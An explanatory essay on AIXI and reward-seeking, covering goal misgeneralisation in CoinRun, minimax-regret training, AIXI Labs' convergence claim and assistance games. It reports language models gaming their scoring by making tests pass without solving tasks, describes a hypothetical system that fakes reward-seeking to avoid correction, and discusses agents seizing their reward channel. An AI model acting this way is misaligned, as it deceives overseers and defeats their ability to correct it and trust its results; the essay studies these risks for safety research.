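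In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a reader asks for proofs or experiments on this point and cites the writer Gwern, who thinks reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner's essay now includes a note that it addresses model-free policy gradients, though he still expects its main lessons to apply more widely.

Cohen's reply concerns agents that have to discover new goals. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another must use some observation, such as the score, to work out what it should do in each game. If it treats that observation as evidence about its goal, it has a reason to interfere with the observation, whatever that observation is called. He grants that a system trained for a single task, such as chess, may simply try to win. In his terms, such a system has a very strong built-in bias about where reward comes from.

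### Rewards an agent can see

Turner and Cohen mostly discuss different agents. Cohen's agents observe their rewards, as AIXI does, while reward may affect Turner's agents only by changing their parameters. Both were true of the LSTMs that Mikulik and colleagues trained on button tasks. Rewards changed the networks' parameters during training, and afterwards the networks still used the rewards they observed to choose between new buttons.

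This matters most when conditions change. If the payments switch from red to blue, an agent that sees its rewards can notice within a few presses, but a network that has fixed parameters and doesn't see its rewards will keep pressing red however many payments it misses. *Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between agents that finish training before they are used, and then only choose actions, and continual learners, which keep acquiring goals while they act.

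Wyeth expects future systems to resemble AIXI more in this respect. Companies want systems that keep learning while they work on tasks that last for weeks, which could mean many reward-based updates within one task. Developers might also show a system its rewards directly to make it easier to steer. Such an agent could learn what determines its rewards, which would make Cohen's argument relevant to it.

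### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue the wrong goal. Its best-known test uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the level.

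The researchers trained networks with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, on many randomly generated levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward function had been correct throughout, but during training it had rewarded going right just as much as going for the coin.

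PPO trains a policy, called the actor, and a value estimate, called the critic. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies, with the critic valuing the wall at the end of a level and the actor moving right. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value peaked just before the wall, so an agent guided by the critic would have stayed there. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through.

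Agents learned different proxies in other tests. Agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In another maze, agents used keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agents went out of their way to collect every key, although half were useless. Some tried to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display.

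Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour. They count a policy as goal-directed if its observed path is more probable under a weighted average of agents that pursue various goals than under a weighted average of fixed policies, called devices. In a small gridworld, a policy that walked to the goal's old location counted as goal-directed, because its path had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent average and 30 under the device average (lower means more probable). A policy that had memorised one route and then got stuck counted as a device, with figures of 72 and 69.

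This test measures only the network's behaviour, so "go right and jump over things" could be either a proxy goal that the network plans for or a search shortcut that needs no goal. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not show whether the networks optimise internally.

AIXI would recover quickly from the same training, even if it began the test almost certain that reaching the right-hand end gave the reward. It would rule out that hypothesis the first time it reached the end without the coin and got no reward. The CoinRun networks could not correct themselves this way because they did not observe their rewards or keep learning during the test. Cohen regards such a failure to consider both explanations as a weakness in capability and expects it to limit how advanced these agents can become.

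### Rare levels and worst-case training

More training of the same kind does not help. *CoinRun* (2023) reports goal misgeneralisation in a standard agent after 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin on the right. Varying the goal's position works better. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved results. In DeepMind's replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze agents needed more variation, and kept using location until the region that could contain the cheese was quite large.

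Letting the agent learn from the new levels may also help. The 2023 study reports that an agent called ACE, which kept learning after the coin had moved but received no information about reward, generalised to the correct goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains mathematically why training can fail to correct a proxy when levels that expose it are rare. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the true goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, distinguishing levels make up a fraction $\alpha$ of training, and training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, a policy that fully pursues the proxy can meet this stopping condition. If distinguishing levels later make up a fraction $\beta$, the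 policy's average return on the true goal falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best possible.

With $\alpha=\varepsilon=0.01$, for example, a policy that ignores the true goal loses at most 0.01 in training. If $\beta=0.95$ and $C=0.8$, it loses more than 0.76 in use. Similar arithmetic underlies Li and Teng's result that a predictor can have a low average loss despite large errors on a rare source. The theorem shows that a misgeneralising policy can remain after training, but not that training will produce one. The CoinRun agents did much better when only 2% of their training levels were exceptions.

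As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary keeps moving it. They prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this worst-case objective also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of the available levels. In gridworld experiments, existing methods of this kind misgeneralised less than ordinary training, though they did not always find the ideal policy. The approach requires designers to be able to create levels that distinguish the intended goal from its proxy and give correct rewards in them.

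### Three ways to stop pursuing reward

In 2026, Wyeth replied to the objection that AIXI's fixed goal makes it useless for studying which goals trained systems acquire. He listed three ways a system that becomes far more capable than people might stop pursuing reward.

In the first case, the system moves from training to use. Rewards no longer update it in the same way, so whatever it was optimising no longer makes sense, and its behaviour becomes hard to predict. In the second case, the system reflects on itself, perhaps realises that rewards are just another physical process, and stops caring about them. It keeps collecting reward to avoid correction until it can act on its new aims. In the third case, the system never cared about reward. It pursued a proxy that worked well until something changed, such as the year, the president or the style of its instructions.

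Wyeth worries about all three to some degree but has come to take the second, and especially the third, less seriously. He argues that a competent system will have had incentives to get reward on a very wide range of tasks and through several changes in training. Neural networks are a concern only because they generalise well, and to the extent that they do, they should generalise somewhat as AIXI does. If a change of date could break the system's goal, it should be just as likely to break its abilities. He says he is confused about parts of the question and does not recommend assuming the problem is solved.

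### Do goals generalise along with abilities?

CoinRun is a direct counterexample to the simplest form of this reasoning, because the agents could still cross the new levels but no longer pursued the goal they seemed to have learned. Wyeth could answer that their training was narrow, and the experiments with more varied coin positions support him.

Training tests an agent's goal less often than its abilities. An agent that misjudges lava loses reward in every level with lava, while an agent that has learned a proxy goal loses reward only in levels where the proxy and the true goal differ. If half the levels contain lava and the two goals differ in one level in a thousand, training has 500 times as many chances to correct the mistake about lava. A network can therefore generalise very well about how the world works while its goal remains largely untested.

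Comparing a learned proxy to a rule that changes on a set date is more convincing when the proxy is strange than when it is simple. "Pursue reward until 2027, then something else" includes an extra condition, which makes the program longer and therefore less likely under AIXI's prior, and probably makes the rule harder for a network to learn too. "Go right" has no extra condition and was at least as easy to learn as "get the coin". It failed because the levels changed.

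Training on many kinds of task should remove many narrow proxies. Suppose a system needed 20 bits to describe a proxy for each kind of task and 500 bits to describe reward in general. With more than 25 kinds of task, describing reward would take fewer bits than describing all the proxies. Turner allows for a similar effect in his essay, since a broad curriculum could reinforce thoughts about reward across many tasks but each task's own proxy only occasionally.

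However, other goals are just as general as reward, such as "satisfy the person who checks the work" or "get the highest visible score". These agree with reward on almost every ordinary task, but differ from it when a checker makes a mistake that the reward does not reflect, or when the agent could alter the reward signal directly. In CoinRun, moving the coin taught agents to pursue the coin instead of the right-hand end of the level. But reaching the coin still earned the reward in every training level, so the results cannot show whether an agent would follow the reward if it were no longer given for reaching the coin.

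AIXI pursues reward because its equation specifies that goal, not because it generalises well. A network could learn to predict as well as AIXI and still use those predictions to pursue another goal. Wyeth's argument is a good reason to expect fewer narrow proxies after broad training, but it does not show that the network would pursue reward instead.

### When AIXI itself seems to have the wrong goal

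Wyeth also suggested that exact AIXI could look as if its goal had misgeneralised. The universal prior includes malign hypotheses, whose false predictions about reward steer the agent towards harmful behaviour. If one of these starts with too much weight, AIXI may keep a bizarre belief about the source of its reward and avoid the actions that would correct it, as it does with a dogmatic prior.

In a version of CoinRun, the malign hypothesis might be that touching a coin anywhere except at the right-hand end of the level permanently stops all rewards. AIXI would then avoid every misplaced coin and run to the end. It would still be maximising expected reward, but with a false belief about what produces it. An observer could easily conclude instead that it had learned to want the end of the level.

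Guiding the agent into a misplaced coin would distinguish AIXI from an agent that wanted to reach the end for its own sake. After a single reward of 10, AIXI would start collecting coins, while the other agent could learn that coins give reward and still run past the next one. The test would not work on a frozen network that never sees rewards, because it could not learn from the coin.

The idea of such hypotheses predates the CoinRun experiments. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of related concerns back to at least 2016 and cite, among others, an essay by Paul Christiano on what the universal prior looks like. Wyeth points out that a wrong goal can be hard to distinguish from a wrong belief, and he is unsure whether AIXI's errors of belief already capture what people want to understand about misaligned goals.

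### Models that exploit their scoring

In 2025 and 2026, evaluators reported that some language models exploited the way their work was scored, for example by getting a program to pass its tests without solving the underlying problem. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, found this behaviour in June 2026 when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not consider the resulting figures robust.

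This kind of behaviour shows that a model can learn to satisfy a scoring rule at the expense of the intended task. Some critics of Turner cite it as proof that language models pursue reward, but it fits at least three explanations. The model may have reward as its goal and represent the score as the source of reward. It may have a proxy goal, such as making tests pass. Or it may have a search shortcut, a habit of trying tricks that worked in training.

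If the scoring program used in training also rewarded such tricks, all three kinds of model would have received more reward by using them. Langosco and colleagues would class this as a misspecified reward, because the agent scores well on the reward it was given, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly on it. Exploits during an evaluation are slightly more informative, because evaluators normally don't update the model on the results, so the exploit isn't reinforced. Such an exploit is consistent with a proxy or a habit, but also with a reward-seeking model that misclassifies the evaluation as training.

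The recent evidence therefore favours neither reward-seeking nor proxies. Turner's choice between pizza and reward suggests a better test. Researchers could give a model a coding task with a visible score that nobody records and a separate check that determines its reward, and tell the model so. A reward-seeking model would focus on the separate check, while one that pursued a high visible score would keep exploiting that score. The result would be informative only if the model believed the explanation, and a model trained on many misleading tasks might reasonably doubt it.

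## Whether stronger agents come closer to AIXI

Nobody can yet tell whether a model that exploits its scoring is pursuing reward, a proxy or no particular goal. Nevertheless, when AIXI Labs announced its founding on 22 July 2026, it said it believes that long-horizon reinforcement learning agents that keep learning "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. If so, we can learn something about future systems from theorems about AIXI, even though today's systems run on heuristics.

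### Four open questions and a flexible target

AIXI Labs calls the idea that stronger agents come closer to AIXI a motivating claim that needs more rigour. It is unsure what path the agents would take and how close they would get, and it gives four open questions as examples.

1. How should theorists model an agent that is part of its world and reasons about itself as it improves?
2. How do limits on computation and model size affect an agent's preference for simple hypotheses?
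3. How should an ideal predictor turn its weights into proper probabilities? Some programs stop producing output, so the universal mixture might give the next bit a 0.5 chance of being 0 and a 0.3 chance of being 1. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.625 and 0.375, while splitting the missing 0.2 equally gives 0.6 and 0.4.
4. Do any limit-computable predictors outperform Solomonoff's?

The phrase "some version of AIXI" is even less specific. AIXI's behaviour depends on its universal machine, and a dogmatic prior can make it follow almost any rule. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions, so an agent that pursues something other than reward might still qualify. Counting more versions as AIXI makes the claim less useful for predicting what any particular agent will do.

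Wyeth provisionally takes what the announcement calls a "modest stance", that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence. That could be true even if no real system ever converged to AIXI.

Support for the stronger claim comes largely from a few people. Wyeth, Hutter and Aram Ebtekar make up the core team of AIXI Labs. Wyeth and Hutter also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, and Hutter and Ebtekar co-wrote a recent paper that defends Solomonoff induction as the ideal for machine learning. Wyeth warns in *the aixi perspective on ai safety* that his career incentives may bias him in favour of the theory.

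### A sequence on paper and a sequence in practice

A commenter on the announcement found it plausible that theorists can define a sequence of long-horizon agents that converges to something like AIXI. But the commenter saw little reason to believe that the systems that developers train by popular methods form such a sequence as they improve.

The first claim needs a proof, and theorists already have several of roughly the right kind. AIXItl approaches AIXI as its limits on time and program length increase, and Self-AIXI and AIQI have convergence theorems under their own assumptions. None of these proofs supports the second claim, because no developer trains systems by raising AIXItl's limits.

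To support the second claim, researchers would have to measure how far real systems of increasing capability are from AIXI and find that the distance falls. They would also need a reason to expect it to keep falling, since it could level off in systems beyond those they measured.

Measuring how close an agent comes to AIXI is not straightforward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., June 2026) points out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a network's architecture and training method together. Comparing AIXI with a network that has already been trained would require giving AIXI the same training data.

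The result also depends on the tests. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the upper bound of machine intelligence because it has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. That score is an average across environments, and AIXI doesn't come first in every one. The two-button box is an example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a prior of 1/3 on the live box.

| Policy | Value in live box | Value in dead box | Average under the prior |
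|---|---|---|---|
| Always press red | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Always press blue | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Full planning | 0.855 | 0.36 | 0.525 |

Full planning ranks second in both boxes but first on average. A developer who tested agents only on live boxes would prefer the one that always presses red, so a higher benchmark score would mean moving away from AIXI. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about large transformers, which may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks but must eventually lose to it as the set becomes more general.

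If "stronger" means having a higher Legg–Hutter score, then stronger agents come closer to AIXI's score by definition. The claim that stronger agents come closer to AIXI is empirical only if strength means what developers measure and pay for.

### Language models as approximations of AIXI

In the discussion below the announcement, a member of AIXI Labs wrote that large language models are the best known approximation of AIXI. On its own, a language model corresponds to AIXI's predictor and lacks the planner. *From AGI to ASI* gives two reasons why a predictor alone may still come close to AIXI. Training a large enough network to minimise log loss could in principle produce a universal predictor, and the work on Self-AIXI and AIQI suggests that a predictor can replace most of the planner. Genewein and colleagues consider these arguments incomplete. The arguments assume that the networks are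 expressive enough and the training methods powerful enough, and today's models still have clear weaknesses in continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning. The convergence claim assumes much the same abilities.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, explain why a good predictor might have to resemble Solomonoff's. Suppose an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0. But the function that gives the remainder of $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$ after division by 19 also fits all three examples, and it maps 0 to 9. Among all the functions that fit, each of the 19 possible answers for 0 is equally common, so the examples alone cannot determine the answer. Applying experience with other functions to this one also requires generalizing, so every learner has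 to start with some bias.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a bias towards what is accessible, meaning whatever a short program can produce from the information the learner already has. For a program on a networked computer, that includes installed software and anything it can download. Call this information $q$, and let $M^q$ be Solomonoff's mixture with access to it. Their theorem compares the total log loss $L$ of $M^q$ on data $x$ with that of any rival predictor $\mu_p$ that has code $p$:

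$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\; \mathrm{MI}^q(p:x)+c.$$

The term $\mathrm{MI}^q(p:x)$ measures how much information the rival's code contains about the data beyond what $q$ already provides, and $c$ is a constant that depends only on the reference machine. A rival can win by more than $c$ only if its code contains such information in advance. For example, a rival with the next 50 tosses of a fair coin stored in its code can win by about 50 bits.

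The theorem shows that no realistic predictor does much better than $M^q$, but a predictor that works differently may do just as well on the data it receives. The theorem also assumes that $M^q$ has unlimited computing time.

Ebtekar and colleagues describe their evidence about real networks as preliminary. Part of it is a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in wide feedforward networks, a disproportionately large share of the possible parameter settings produce functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A random setting that fits the data is therefore likely to produce a fairly simple function. Narrow networks are related to short programs but not identical to them, and nobody knows yet whether this bias toward simple functions extends to short programs in general, or how practical training methods affect it.

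*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, by Hector Zenil and colleagues, tested more directly whether scale helps. It gave digit sequences from a class of 177,591 programs to 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, and compared each model with the KT estimate, the counting rule that context trees use. A mixture that gives this rule a weight $w$ can never fall more than $\log_2(1/w)$ bits behind it, however long the sequence. For a weight of 0.1, the limit is 3.32 bits. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 symbols, the three models nearest the limit levelled off at 7 to 13 bits, while others kept falling further behind. The paper found no sign that greater size or further training after the main phase brought the models closer to a mixture weighted by program length.

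The limit of 3.32 bits is weak evidence because it depends on a weight the researchers chose. A universal mixture might give the counting rule a weight of one in 10,000, and could then fall 13 bits behind. The three models that levelled off are therefore compatible with some universal mixture. The models that kept falling further behind are stronger evidence against convergence, although 256 symbols are too few to distinguish endless growth from a large constant. Zenil and colleagues also treat frontier systems such as Fable and Astra separately, because they regard them as partly symbolic and no longer purely statistical. Their result is evidence against convergence among fairly small language models, but they did not test the strongest systems.

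### Reward as a signal of what people want

The commenter doubted the second claim because, in their view, AIXI and practical AI solve different problems. AIXI's problem is to maximise the reward it receives. Developers of practical AI use reward to get the behaviour they want, and it is useful only while it does that. The commenter thinks the developers' problem is structured like an assistance game.

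In an assistance game, a person and a machine have the same goal, which is to satisfy the person's preferences $\theta$ as well as possible. The person knows $\theta$, but the machine starts with only a prior over it and learns more from what the person does, including any ratings the person gives. The machine maximises the expected value of $u(\theta,\text{outcome})$, whereas AIXI maximises the expected sum of the ratings.

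Suppose a robot is clearing a desk, and its operator is equally likely to want loose papers kept or thrown away. Treating a sheet correctly is worth 1, and treating it wrongly 0. The robot keeps one sheet, and the operator types a rating that reflects the true preference 90% of the time. A good rating raises the probability that the operator wants papers kept from 0.5 to 0.9, so the robot expects 0.9 from the next sheet. If the robot could reach the keyboard, it would type the same rating whatever the operator wanted, so by Bayes' rule the probability would stay at 0.5. A robot playing the assistance game therefore gains nothing by typing, but an AIXI robot that has learned that its reward comes from the keyboard gets the highest reward every time it types.

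The commenter was therefore unimpressed by the 2022 argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that advanced agents would take control of their reward. The agents in that argument face a problem in which the reward doesn't have to convey what anyone wants. But developers have settled on pretraining followed by reinforcement learning in episodes, with a fairly secure reward channel. People can judge an episode relatively easily, and shared pretraining may make it easier to predict how a model will generalise. The commenter expects this arrangement to last because it solves the signalling problem, and expects developers to broaden it only in ways that still solve it.

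AIXI Labs had not answered this comment by mid-September 2026, but several replies are possible. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne had already considered assistance games and argued that a machine may fail to learn what people value if it understands that it observes them only through its hardware. The commenter had read this and objected that people also know they perceive each other through eyes and ears, yet still learn what others want. The commenter also found it odd to combine an ideal learner with the crudest possible signal from the human. The comparison with people shows that knowing how one perceives others need not prevent learning what they want. But people start with a good idea of how others' behaviour relates to their wishes, and a machine would need a prior that gives it a similar idea. If the desk robot gave enough weight to the hypothesis that its operator simply likes high numbers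 in the log, it would start typing them again.

Another reply uses the flexibility of "some version of AIXI". If the person counts as part of the environment, the machine can average over its uncertainty about $\theta$ and assign a utility to each history $h$:

$$U(h)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid h)\,u(\theta,h).$$

An agent that maximised $U$ under a universal prior would resemble AIXI but pursue the person's preferences, so the convergence claim could keep its wording. However, someone has to supply $P(\theta\mid h)$, the rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, because AIXI's prior over observations and rewards doesn't contain one. Results about agents that tamper with their rewards also wouldn't automatically apply to this agent.

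AIXI Labs could also reply that it agrees about which problem matters. Its announcement describes the central question as how to teach an agent to act on people's behalf without corrupting the teaching as it continues. In May 2026, Wyeth had claimed in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* that all approaches to alignment face the same obstacle. On this view, developers want the agent described by the assistance game but may get the kind of learner AIXI describes.

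The kind of learner developers get depends partly on what they choose to train. In the same discussion, AIXI Labs said it would not recommend using reinforcement learning to make language models more like AIXI, and would if anything argue against it. This advice makes sense only if convergence toward AIXI can be avoided, or at least slowed.

The commenter said a more persuasive demonstration would start with agents trained in episodes, as today's are, and gradually lengthen their horizons. Each agent would be better at the assistance game than the last, until one stopped responding to the human signal, as AIXI would. This would address the claim about what happens in practice, unlike theorems about agents that only ever maximise reward.

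### Why a limited agent needs heuristics

Even an agent with exactly AIXI's goal could not carry out AIXI's calculation. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computation, but that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to keep making steady gains in intelligence.

Brute force would achieve little, judging by their own figures. They put the growth in computation for the largest training runs at about fourfold a year, or about a millionfold per decade. Exhaustive search in the two-button box has six branches per step, so a million times the computation extends it by fewer than eight steps. AIXItl's work doubles with every extra bit of program length, so the same increase lets it consider programs 20 bits longer, which is two or three characters of text.

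*From AGI to ASI* concludes that giving brute-force search more computation fails in almost every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. Progress has come from making search more efficient with better priors, heuristics, simplified models and learned estimates of value.

AIXI Labs gives a similar argument for studying AIXI rather than an efficient algorithm. Nobody has efficient, provably correct algorithms for environments as general as AIXI's, and requiring worst-case guarantees would exclude too much. AIXI Labs describes artificial intelligence as the discipline of applying learned heuristics to problems that are intractable in the worst case.

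For example, suppose an environment multiplies two random 2,000-digit prime numbers, shows the agent the product, and rewards it for typing both primes. A short program can describe this environment, so AIXI's prior gives it a reasonable weight. Once AIXI has learned the rule, it finds the answer by evaluating every possible response. No known method lets an ordinary computer find the primes in a feasible time, so a limited agent misses the reward however well it understands the rule.

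Suppose instead that the environment always picks two primes that are close together. An agent can then factor their product by looking for a slightly larger square that exceeds the product by another square. For 8,633, the first candidate is $93^2=8{,}649$, which exceeds it by $16=4^2$, so the factors are $93-4=89$ and $93+4=97$. An agent that learned this heuristic would collect the reward quickly in this environment, but the heuristic is far too slow for most other numbers.

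The argument shows that a limited agent needs heuristics to do well on such problems, but a programmer could supply them by hand. As historical evidence for learning them instead, Ebtekar and colleagues cite Rich Sutton's observation that building in human ideas about how thinking works has failed in the long run. In computer vision, networks with little built-in structure overtook hand-designed image features, and networks with even less structure have since largely replaced them.

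The prime-number environment also shows why AIXI Labs' second open question matters. The environment has a short description but takes an enormous amount of computation to solve, so a preference for short programs does not keep an agent's problems feasible. If factoring is as hard as it seems, every agent with a feasible amount of computation will score below AIXI here, and its average over all computable environments will stay below AIXI's too. Genewein and colleagues mention a version of AIXI with a "speed prior", which makes the agent computable by restricting its hypotheses. Penalising slow hypotheses would not remove the difficulty, because the environment only multiplies primes, which is fast, while the agent has to factor the result, which is slow. Real agents could at most converge to AIXI on problems they have enough computation to solve.

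### Equal returns from different methods

If limited agents always need heuristics, convergence in method is impossible. Convergence in behaviour requires only that the heuristics make fewer and smaller errors.

Two agents play a game with 21 matches. Players take turns removing one, two or three matches, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first agent searches every possible continuation, of which there are 223,317 at the start. The second always leaves its opponent a multiple of four. Both begin by taking one match and win every game in which they move first. Each position they face has only one winning move, so they make identical moves throughout, and an observer could not distinguish them by their play or their returns.

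The two agents play differently when the rules change. Suppose players may now take up to four matches, both agents know this, and 18 matches remain. The searching agent takes three and leaves 15, which is a winning position for it. The other agent takes two and leaves 16, and a good opponent takes one and wins. Training on both versions of the game could teach the second agent to leave a multiple of one more than the maximum a player can take. That rule is still a heuristic and involves no search, but it makes no errors in either version.

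With 101 matches under the original rules, the searching agent faces more than $10^{26}$ possible continuations, so it has to stop early and guess. The agent with the simple rule takes one match, leaves 100 and still wins. The searching agent now plays less like AIXI than the agent with the simple rule, even though it uses AIXI's method.

The theorems for Self-AIXI and AIQI likewise bound how much value an agent loses, but they don't require it to plan as AIXI does. A test of the convergence claim should therefore measure how much value stronger agents lose when rules, opponents and rewards change. Finding a heuristic inside an agent would not refute the claim, but it would count heavily against the claim if agents' benchmark scores rose while their errors under such changes stayed as large.
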